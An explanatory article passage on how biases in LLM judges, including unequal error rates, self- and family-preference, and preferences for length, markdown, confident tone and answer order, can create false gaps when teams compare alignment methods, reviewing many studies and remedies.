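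| | True pass rate | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.3% | 48 | 14 | 62% |
| B, same error rates as A | 68.3% | 61.5 | 9.5 | 71% |
| B, more bad answers passed | 53.3% | 48 | 23 | 71% |

The verdicts alone can't tell a team whether B is 15 points better or no better at all. In general, the judged gap has three parts:

judged gap = J × true gap + θ × (difference in sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (difference in false-pass rate)

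Here J is the judge's J for A's answers, θ is B's true pass rate, and the false-pass rate is 1 − specificity. Each difference is B's rate minus A's. In the last row of the table, the first two parts are zero and the third is 0.467 × 0.193, or 9 points.

The last two parts matter most when the methods are close, because they can then more easily outweigh the true gap. If B were truly 5 points worse than A, this judge would shrink the measured gap to 3 points. If the judge also passed 36% of B's bad answers instead of 30%, the two methods would look equal, and at any higher rate B would look better.

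Li traces this decomposition to work on medical statistics from 1954. Epidemiologists call errors non-differential misclassification when they are equally likely in both groups, and differential misclassification when they are not. Differential misclassification can bias a result in either direction. In simulations for *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a five-point difference in sensitivity between vaccinated and unvaccinated people typically raised the estimated odds ratio by 9% or lowered it by 4%, depending on which group had the higher sensitivity.

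Unequal errors are common among LLM judges too, at least when they grade coding agents. Li took 20 pairs of related agent versions, had three judges grade their solutions to 250 software issues, and used automated tests as the reference. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, unequal errors detectably changed the measured gap between versions. In eight, a developer relying only on the judge would have announced an upgrade that the test results didn't establish. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. The 32 in 60 may not carry over to alignment pilots, because tests are an imperfect reference for code and a broken patch differs from an evasive or sycophantic answer.

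It is hard to predict which method judge errors will favor. Li's judges wrongly accepted more failed patches from the more capable agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an apparently opposite pattern on multiple-choice questions, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. Some of this would probably happen even if a judge's error rates were the same for every model, because weaker models produce more wrong answers that the judge can accept by mistake. But the overstatement was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family, which suggests that the error rates did differ between models.

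### More prompts make a false gap look certain

If A and B are equally good and the judge's leniency towards B accounts for the whole 9 points, a larger pilot will measure those 9 points more precisely. The table assumes that a quarter of the prompts are discordant and centres each interval on the expected result:

| Prompts | 95% interval for B's lead | Chance of a significant false result |
|---|---|---|
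| 100 | −1 to +19 points | 44% |
| 240 | +3 to +15 points | 80% |
| 1,000 | +6 to +12 points | over 99% |
| 10,000 | +8 to +10 points | over 99% |

The true difference is zero in every row. The pilot of 100 prompts is the least misleading of the four because its interval usually includes zero.

Extra answers per prompt don't correct the judge's bias, and extra training runs may not either. If method B reliably teaches models a style that the judge is lenient towards, every seed will produce a model with the same unearned advantage, and the results will look consistent across seeds.

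### Why high agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers often justify using raw judge scores by showing that the judge agrees well with people on a sample of answers. Arawjo tested this defence in simulations where the conditions being compared did not truly differ, so any significant result was a false positive. The simulated judge favoured some conditions by a fixed amount. Arawjo also varied the judge's random error, which changes how well it agrees with people.

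On rating scales, higher agreement often meant more false positives. With raw judge scores, the false positive rate peaked at an agreement of about 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. These agreement values come from measures such as weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

A biased judge with a lot of random error agrees poorly with people, but its scores are too noisy to show the small false gap its bias creates. Removing the random error improves agreement and makes the false gap easier to detect. The risk of a false positive disappears again when agreement is close to perfect, probably because of rounding. If a judge's only error is to add a third of a point, every score rounds back to the right whole number. On continuous scores, which aren't rounded, false positives kept rising with the correlation between judge and human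 scores. The false positive rate for a simulated judge with random error but no bias stayed at about 5% throughout.

With pass/fail grades, false positives did become less common as kappa rose. But even at a kappa of 0.81, a level of agreement most researchers would be pleased to report, the false-positive rate was still about 37%.

These rates depend heavily on how much bias the simulation contains, and Arawjo chose levels that were meant to be severe. The largest shift in the main simulations was 0.30 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Raw scores on numerical scales gave false positives about 15% to 17% of the time, averaged over a mixture of bias and noise levels. The 37% is evidence that a high kappa can coexist with a high risk, not an estimate of how many published comparisons are wrong.

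A pooled agreement figure can hide a judge's bias toward one method because it doesn't show which method's answers the errors fall on. Suppose people would pass 62 of 100 answers from each of two methods, A and B, and the judge's only errors are to pass nine of B's bad answers. The judged pass rates are then 62% for A and 71% for B. The gap is due entirely to judge errors, yet the judge agrees with people on 191 of the 200 answers and has a kappa of 0.90. When both methods contribute the same number of answers, the false gap can be as large as twice the overall disagreement rate. It is usually smaller, since real mistakes tend to fall on both methods and partly cancel, but the pooled figure alone doesn't show how much they cancel.

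Kappa also wouldn't help much in choosing between the two accounts of B in the earlier table. Over all 200 answers, it would be about 0.62 if the error rates were equal and 0.51 if they were not. With 50 human-graded answers, the standard error of kappa is about 0.12, so a typical validation sample could easily fail to show the difference. Even a precise estimate wouldn't show which account is right, because kappa can fall for many reasons other than unequal error rates.

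### A false finding from 860 essays

Arawjo also shows this happening with real texts and judges, using 860 argumentative essays by US students learning English. The essays covered four topics: being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology and positive attitudes. Trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 5, and Arawjo picked these topics because their average scores were nearly the same, between 3.06 and 3.15. Arawjo then analysed the essays as a researcher might without the full set of human scores.

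The procedure was more careful than that of many pilots. Six language models from six providers scored every essay, guided by human-rated examples from other topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The judges were checked against a random sample of 30 essays per topic, each with the average of two human ratings. Weighted kappa was 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial agreement".

A standard test for differences among the four topics gave a p-value of 0.00019 on the judges' scores. Three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Essays on distance learning, for example, scored 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). The same overall test on the human scores for all 860 essays gave a p-value of 0.47.

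The judges rated the essays on being busy 0.15 points too high on average, and those on distance learning 0.06 points too low. These errors are small on a five-point scale and barely affect kappa, which depends mostly on whether the judges can tell strong essays from weak ones. But together they shift the comparison between the two topics by 0.21 points, and with 860 essays a difference of that size looks highly significant. Averaging the six judges' scores reduced their individual errors but did not remove the biases they shared.

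A different validation sample would probably not have revealed the problem. Arawjo redrew the sample of 30 essays per topic 300 times, and the median kappa was 0.63. The false finding was the same every time because it came from the judges' scores for all 860 essays and didn't depend on which ones people had checked. Estimators that combine human and judge scores can correct this kind of error, and one removed the false finding here.

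The demonstration is a single case, chosen because the human scores showed almost no difference, so it can't be used to estimate how often such findings occur. It also compares different topics. In a paired pilot, a judge that is lenient about one topic will usually be lenient towards both methods. The judge biases that comparison when it favours something that one method's answers have more of, such as length or a familiar style.

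### How often this happens with real labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as identifying a tweet's political stance, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each model's labels.

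When the human labels showed no significant difference, the models' labels showed one 26% to 33% of the time, depending on the model. The rate for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, was 26%. Its labels also missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed, and in another 4% of those cases they showed a significant difference in the wrong direction. High accuracy only partly protected against wrong conclusions: on one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a common measure of classification accuracy, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

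Part of this comes from how Baumann and colleagues count errors. They record a false positive if the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, although the two results are nearly identical. Mismatches were most common near the 0.05 threshold but remained frequent well away from it. For several models and tasks, the model's mistakes also distorted the results more than the same amount of random error would have, which suggests systematic bias. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. A lower error rate would limit the size of a false gap, but it wouldn't ensure that the remaining errors fall equally on both groups.

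With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was around 10%. When the researchers combined human labels with a much larger number of uncorrected model labels, it was 30% to 40%. However, using only 100 human labels gives low power, and even with 1,000 the overall risk of a wrong conclusion, including missed differences, was still about 20%.

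## Experiments on judges favouring their own and related models

In the example, a judge that passed 49% of B's bad answers but only 30% of A's would create the whole 9-point gap by itself. A judge might favour B in this way because it is related to B. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of other models from its developer or lineage. Zheng and colleagues discussed self-preference in 2023 under the name self-enhancement bias.

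Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that writes the best answers ought to prefer them. Researchers have tried several ways of separating favouritism from quality, and their estimates of the bias range from zero to nearly three places in a ranking of eight.

### Raw gaps and what they mix together

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text by other models or by people. Across the models the researchers fine-tuned, self-preference increased roughly linearly with this ability. This raised the worry that a judge might favour an answer because it recognises the author.

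The simplest measure of self-preference is the average score a judge gives its own work minus the average it gives other models' work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, calculated this gap for ten models that rated one another's work on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 rated its own work 1.09 points higher than the rest and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The gap can't distinguish favouritism from real differences in quality. Nearly every judge put Kimi's work among the best, so much of Kimi's apparent favouritism may be accurate scoring.

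### Human votes and checkable answers

Arena (2026), the company behind the Chatbot Arena website, reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This figure is relative, so if people chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, the model acting as judge would choose them in 68%.

A gap between the judge's ratings and the voters' can have causes other than self-preference. If LLM judges all favour a certain style more than people do, they will all overrate the models that write that way, including some of the judges themselves. Comparing the judge's ratings with those of other LLM judges, as well as with people's, would show how much of the gap is specific to its own answers.

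*Play Favorites* (2025) uses expert ratings instead of public votes. It covers nine judges and more than 5,000 answers, and tests whether a judge scores its own answers higher than other models' answers after controlling for the experts' ratings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers. The approach relies on the experts noticing everything that matters, since the calculation would count any real merit they missed as bias.

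Maths, factual questions and code avoid that problem because a program or an answer key can determine which answer is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) used such tasks with models from at least seven families. Self-preference is harmful when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, but not when its own answer is the correct one. Models that were better at the tasks were also better judges, and much of the self-preference among capable models was justified.

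Even harmful votes, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, need a baseline. A judge's wrong answers come from questions it finds hard, and it is likely to judge answers to those questions badly whoever wrote them. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time, and for another model's wrong answer 35% of the time on similar questions. Only the extra 5 percentage points look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applied this correction to 37,448 queries, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. Chae and colleagues cite the same work as attributing almost 90% of measured self-preference to the judge's difficulty with the questions. The two figures are compatible, because an effect can shrink a lot and still be significant in a large sample.

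It isn't clear how far this reassurance applies to alignment pilots, because a judge's own preferences can influence its verdicts more when there is no correct answer to check them against.

### Pairs of equal quality

Measuring this bias on open-ended answers requires a proxy for their true quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses independent verdicts on each answer, called "gold judgments", and measures how far a judge's verdicts on its own answers depart from them. This measurement can only be as accurate as the gold judgments.

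Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare only answers that seem equally good. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored them from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. A judge should have no reason to choose its own answer more often than an equal one from another model, so they measure how often it chooses its own and subtract a baseline taken from comparisons that exclude the judge's answers.

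They found that more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. This may be partly because of how they define equal quality. The two scoring models differed by a median of 0.38 points on the same answer, more than the 0.25-point margin for calling two answers equal. With scores this noisy, some pairs counted as equal are not, and the better answer in such a pair will more often come from the stronger model. A strong judge that picks its own answer may therefore be right more often than the design assumes.

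Yang and colleagues had three experts check the pairs by sorting 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality. The experts' groupings matched the automated labels on whether two answers were equal in quality for 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable agreement for deliberately hard cases, but it leaves room for the kind of error described above.

### The same answer in front of different judges

If the answer stays the same and only the judge changes, differences in answer quality drop out. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models each answered every question, and the same eight then ranked all the answers from best to worst without seeing who had written them. For each answer:

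rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the author

A positive value means that a model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. All eight models had positive values, averaging 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average was about half that.

The published win rates and rank biases also give the average place that each answer received. These are the figures for five of the eight models:

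| Model | Average place from outside judges | Average place from itself | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

Sol ranked answers close to first when the other judges considered them average. The two Qwen models almost never ranked themselves first, so a study that counted only wins would have missed their positive rank bias.

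The sizes of these biases are hard to compare across models. Claude Opus 5's bias seems modest, but the outside judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could raise them by only one place, and it raised them by almost that much. The Qwen results, by contrast, may overstate the bias. A judge that ranked at random would place every answer 4.5th on average, so a judge with a lot of random error will pull its own weak answers towards the middle without favouring them. This could explain all of a 0.3-place bias, but it can't explain Sol's bias, because the outside judges already placed Sol's answers near the middle.

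Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. A strict judge can give every model low scores and still rank its own answers first. A team that checked for self-preference using average scores alone would have concluded that Terra judged its own answers harshly.

The main weakness is that the outside judges are language models too. If Sol detected merits that the others missed, this measure would count its greater accuracy as bias. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so it is unclear which judges' rankings physicians would support.

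### A test that removes the writing

Chae and colleagues got a very different result with a task that contained no model-written text. Each of ten models chose 20 items for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences describing characters, events, settings and styles. The models then rated these selections without knowing which model had made each one. Because all the selections came from the same list, no model could favour its own phrasing.

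Some raw gaps were large, as with Kimi. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. Across ten judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points on the seven-point scale remained. It came from two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same score. Without them, the estimate was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. A judge that scores nearly everything the same can seem to favour its own selections because it doesn't mark them down when other judges do.

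Chae and colleagues take this as evidence that apparent self-preference may be largely a measurement artefact. But it fits equally well with real self-preference that works through writing, because their task involved no writing. The selections still carried a signature of the model that made them, which a simple classifier could identify about half the time, against 10% by chance. That signature evidently didn't raise scores on average.

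An average effect of zero also doesn't mean that each judge is unbiased. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, they found no significant average effect but a lot of variation, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points. A pilot usually has one judge, so if that judge is lenient on its own work, there is no harsher judge to offset the bias.

In a second experiment, the judges saw a label with each selection, either "your own selection" or "another language model". The labels were false half the time. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by about 0.4 points on average. The selection's true source made almost no difference to the scores.

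When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This study and Chae's used different labels, which may explain why their results look contradictory. Chae's judges saw the label "your own selection", while Ansari's saw a product name and had to connect it with themselves. Ansari's judges also had all eight answers to compare, whereas Chae's rated one selection at a time and had less other information to use.

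### Recognition, familiar wording and shared beliefs

Judges may favour their own answers because they recognise them. The fine-tuning results from 2024 support this explanation, and the label experiment shows that a judge's score can change when a piece of work is labelled as its own. But recognition can't easily explain why rank bias didn't grow when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names.

Another explanation is that judges give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict. A language model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and its own answers tend to contain words it rates as likely. Ansari and colleagues describe earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that judges rated such text more highly than people did. A judge with this bias would favour its own answers even without recognising them, and would also favour those of closely related models.

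Judges may favour their own model's answers for an even simpler reason. A reader of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, the Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2024 experiment, pointed out that a judge often has to work out its own answer before grading another's. Two copies of one model will tend to reach the same answer, so each will tend to mark the other correct. In an alignment pilot, a judge that shares a model's mistaken belief about a safe drug dose will pass the dangerous answer, however it is worded.

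Familiar wording or shared beliefs seem to explain the bias better than deliberate favouritism does. This is a problem for pilots because a team can hide the name of the model that wrote an answer much more easily than it can hide that model's style or beliefs.

### Preference for models from the same family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour models from their own family, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge saw its own answers. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

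The obvious measure is a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others. To see what goes wrong with it, write the support that judge j gives family c as:

support = 50% + strength of c + affinity between j and c

Comparing different families in front of one judge leaves the strength of the judge's own family in the result. Comparing different judges on one family cancels it. Support here means the share of comparisons that the family wins, with ties counting half:

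| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift from its own judge | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | 0 points |

Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked fair by the obvious measure, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the family held fixed, Qwen and Yi had the same lift. The average lift over all four was 6.7 points.

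Awuni and colleagues also had people label some of the pairs. Controlling for the human verdicts didn't reduce the effect, so the labels provide no evidence that the judges were simply recognising better answers. However, the judges were fairly weak. They matched the human consensus 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always giving the most common label, and more than half of their paired verdicts changed winner when the answers were swapped. Random error could account for Yi's lift in particular, since a judge that guesses gives every family 50%.

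The study also has some of the best evidence on whether familiar wording explains the preference. The judges gave a typical token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because predictability may go along with shared content or habits of reasoning.

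Ansari and colleagues found family preference in newer and stronger models. On average, judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't isolate the preference for a sibling model. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, the average would have been about half as large. Combined with the 1.22 places for a judge's own answers, it implies that, compared with judges from other families, judges favoured their own answers by about 1.4 places and their sibling's by about 1.15. This rough calculation from two pooled averages suggests that replacing a judge with another model from the same developer would remove little of the bias.

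### Training data and feedback from the judge's family

Most alignment pilots compare methods that start from the same base model. If models A and B are both versions of Llama and the judge is too, its family preference should favour both about equally. That may shrink the measured gap between them, but it won't usually create a lead for either.

This protection fails if one method brings its model closer to the judge. Preference leakage is favouritism that arises when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. Suppose method A trains on answers written by people, method B trains on answers written by a GPT model, and the judge is another GPT model. B's model has learned to write more like the judge, even though both methods started from the same Llama checkpoint. An alignment method in which Claude writes the training conversations has the same problem with a Claude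 judge.

Suppose the judge gives B a 6.7-point advantage in pass rate for this reason. That is the average lift Awuni and colleagues found for win rates, used here only to give a sense of scale. Dividing the remaining 2.3 points of the measured gap by the example judge's J of 0.6 gives a true lead of about 4 points instead of 15.

Training on feedback from a model in the judge's family may be a greater risk than training on example answers from one. If a GPT model scored B's outputs during training, the method pushed B towards whatever that model rewards, including answers it mistakenly scores highly. A closely related judge will probably make many of the same mistakes, so a high score for B would partly reflect those shared mistakes rather than better answers.

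One experiment comes close to the case of two differently aligned versions of a model. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them rate the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores it gave, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. This is mildly reassuring for a team whose judge shares some character training with one of its models. But stories are an indirect test, because a character's values may matter more when the judge decides whether a refusal was right.

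### What reduces the bias

Hiding the models' names takes little effort. It prevents label effects like the one Chae and colleagues found, and stops a model's reputation from influencing its scores. A team should also avoid asking a model to grade an answer in the conversation where it wrote it, since that reveals whose answer it is. But all eight of Ansari's judges favoured their own answers even with the names hidden, so blind judging leaves most of this bias in place.

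The evidence on rubrics is mixed. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked only for an overall ranking, the bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as the 1.22 with the criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that self-preference persists even with objective yes/no criteria. Yang and colleagues, however, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one dimension at a time. The difference may be that Ansari's judges scored each criterion but could then rank the answers however they liked, whereas Yang's method splits up the comparison itself.

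*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* found that asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict reduced harmful self-preference. That result comes from maths, facts and code, where reasoning can expose an error. Reasoning may help less when the judge has to decide whether a reply was too preachy.

Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), study ways to make it harder for a judge to recognise its own text. A team could, for example, have an unrelated model paraphrase every answer before grading. In an alignment pilot, the paraphrase could change the behaviour under study by dropping a warning or softening an insult. Paraphrasing also doesn't address beliefs that the judge shares with the model being evaluated.

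The most direct remedy for this bias is to use a judge whose developer made neither the base model nor any model that wrote training data or gave feedback for either method. This can be hard to confirm, because developers don't always disclose which models' outputs they trained on. Such a judge still has its own biases, so some teams use a panel of judges from several model families.

If the team has already used a related judge, it can have an unrelated one grade the same answers and compare B's lead under each. A much larger lead under the related judge is a warning sign of favouritism, although the two judges may differ for reasons unrelated to family. A stronger check is to train two versions of B, each on data from a different model family, and have a judge from each family grade both. If each judge prefers the version trained on its own family's data, general differences in quality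 or strictness can't explain the pattern.

Even the simpler check needs about 520 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 6.7-point difference between the two leads, assuming the two judges disagree on 15% of answers and their disagreements are independent. With the example's 100 prompts, the difference would have to be about 15 points for the same chance of detection.

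## Experiments on length, format and answer order

A judge unrelated to either model may still favour B because B's answers are longer, have more bullet points or always come first. To test for these biases, researchers change one surface feature of an answer, keep the content the same, and count how often the judge's verdict changes.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) takes answers that people had marked right or wrong and adds phrases such as "I'm not sure". A judge with a reference answer then grades both versions. As the judge, Llama-3-70B changed its verdict on 4.2% of GPT-4's correct answers, failing 3.6% that it had passed and passing 0.6% that it had failed. The 4.2% measures the judge's sensitivity to the phrases, and the net loss of 3 points measures its bias. Only the net loss would change a model's pass rate. With the smaller Llama-3-8B as the judge,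 the net loss was 47 points.

Rewriting an answer without changing its content is hard, because a language model usually does the rewriting. *BiasScope* (2026) prompts the model to keep the core content and roughly the same length, but also lets it adjust the reasoning. If the new reasoning is worse, the judge may be right to change its verdict.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, describe a misleading pilot in which GPT-4o-mini seemed to penalize hedging. The pilot had 80 items, built from only five questions in four language varieties. The judge accepted 19 of 20 correct answers stated flatly but only 12 of 20 with a hedge such as "I think". Datta and Baitalik later found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous. With repaired templates and 5,120 items, the acceptance rates were 99.84% and 99.92%.

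### Length

Length bias is a judge's tendency to reward longer (or shorter) answers regardless of quality. The best-known demonstration comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise. Some of this difference may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful, but the benchmark is easy to game if one line of instructions can move the win rate by 41 points.

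Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

log-odds that the model wins = model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term

The model term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the length term, d is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Because tanh flattens out, going from 300 to 400 extra words matters less than going from 0 to 100. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning, and Dubois and colleagues fit it separately for each model. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

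After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the win probability for each instruction, and average the results. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answer is a standard deviation longer than the other's. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, which gives the longer answer a 68% chance of winning, compared with 50% when the term is set to zero.

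This correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models with long answers fell eight. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value for that improvement was 0.07.

A regression of this kind can also reward bad answers for being short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty that keeps φ small lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. An alignment method could produce the same pattern by accident if it taught a model to give short refusals to prompts it handles badly.

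Newer judges don't all prefer longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, with no new facts. The expected verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, and the table also gives the equivalent score for answers formatted in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) over plain prose:

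| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. Claude's score is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless most of its other verdicts were ties. The positive scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to be explained by chance.

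Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. A judge can therefore favour useful detail and still reward padding.

A team can also equalise length before judging, but asking for a word count isn't enough. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four models to summarise 200 news articles at a tenth of the original length. Only 7% to 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target, depending on the model. They then had a program count the words and send each summary back until it fit. Before this step, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and afterwards it won 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary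 can cover more of the article, but they collected no human ratings to check this against.

### Format and tone

The markdown scores in the table are mostly larger than the length scores. Soumik showed each pair in both orders, so position can't explain the markdown scores. The preference was strongest for maths and factual questions, where Claude and Gemini Pro scored between 0.9 and 1, and weakest for creative writing, where Claude scored zero.

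Headings and bullets make some technical answers easier to read, so a preference for them isn't always a bias. To check, Soumik and one volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges with strong preferences and 53% for GPT-4o. Two readers is a very small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs, but even the upper end of the interval for the human rate (70%) is well below Gemini Pro's 97%.

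*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, searches for features that explain cases where people and LLM judges disagree. It then tests these features on cases where people and judges agree, by rewriting an answer to add one feature and measuring how often the judge reverses its verdict. If the rewriting leaves quality unchanged, each reversal moves the judge from a verdict people shared to one they would reject.

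According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. Rewriting answers to focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, and technical jargon and narrative structure about 8% each. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of list rewrites and in 36.6% of separate tests that altered length. A regression-based correction similar to AlpacaEval's undid about 32% of the shifts caused by bias.

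GPT-4o's results look very different in the two studies, with Soumik finding it almost neutral on both length and markdown. This may be partly because a reversal rate counts changes in both directions, while Soumik's score lets them cancel out. The rewrites may also have changed more than presentation, since a "comprehensive" list can seem more complete than the paragraph it replaces, and a focus on implementation is arguably content.

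Tone matters most when the judge compares two answers directly. In Datta and Baitalik's repaired test, GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly every correct answer, hedged or not, when it graded them one at a time. When it compared two correct answers that differed only in the hedge, it chose the unhedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called a tie in the other four. But it chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one only twice in 1,280 comparisons.

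These were short factual questions with a reference answer, so the judge had little else to separate the pair. But Jeong, Park and colleagues also found in *The Comparative Trap* that judges favour long answers and authoritative tones more strongly when they compare two answers than when they grade each one alone. This is a reason for a team that expects its method to change tone to use the pass/fail format in the example pilot.

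### Answer order

In head-to-head judging, the verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this position bias in 15 judges in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with Soumik's paper. They gave each judge the same pairs of answers in both orders and measured how often the same answer won both times. They also repeated some prompts unchanged and found that random variation didn't explain why verdicts changed with the order. The direction of the bias varied between tasks even for the same judge, so a team can't measure it once and subtract it from later results.

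Judges were much less consistent when the two answers were close in quality, while prompt length made little difference. A small bonus for answers in one position could explain this, because it changes the verdict only when the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus, as it often is in an alignment pilot.

Shi and colleagues' measure of the quality gap probably exaggerates this pattern. They calculate the gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, using the judge's own verdicts and counting each inconsistent one as half a win. A judge that always chose the first answer would give every model a win rate of 50%, making all the answers look equally good.

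Answer order affected the verdicts when Soumik's five judges compared answers from different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 12 ties in 400 comparisons, but the number rose to 54 when Soumik ran both orders and counted disagreements as ties. Soumik reports that position bias is now negligible, at 0.04 or less for all five judges, but that test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can detect and score as a tie.

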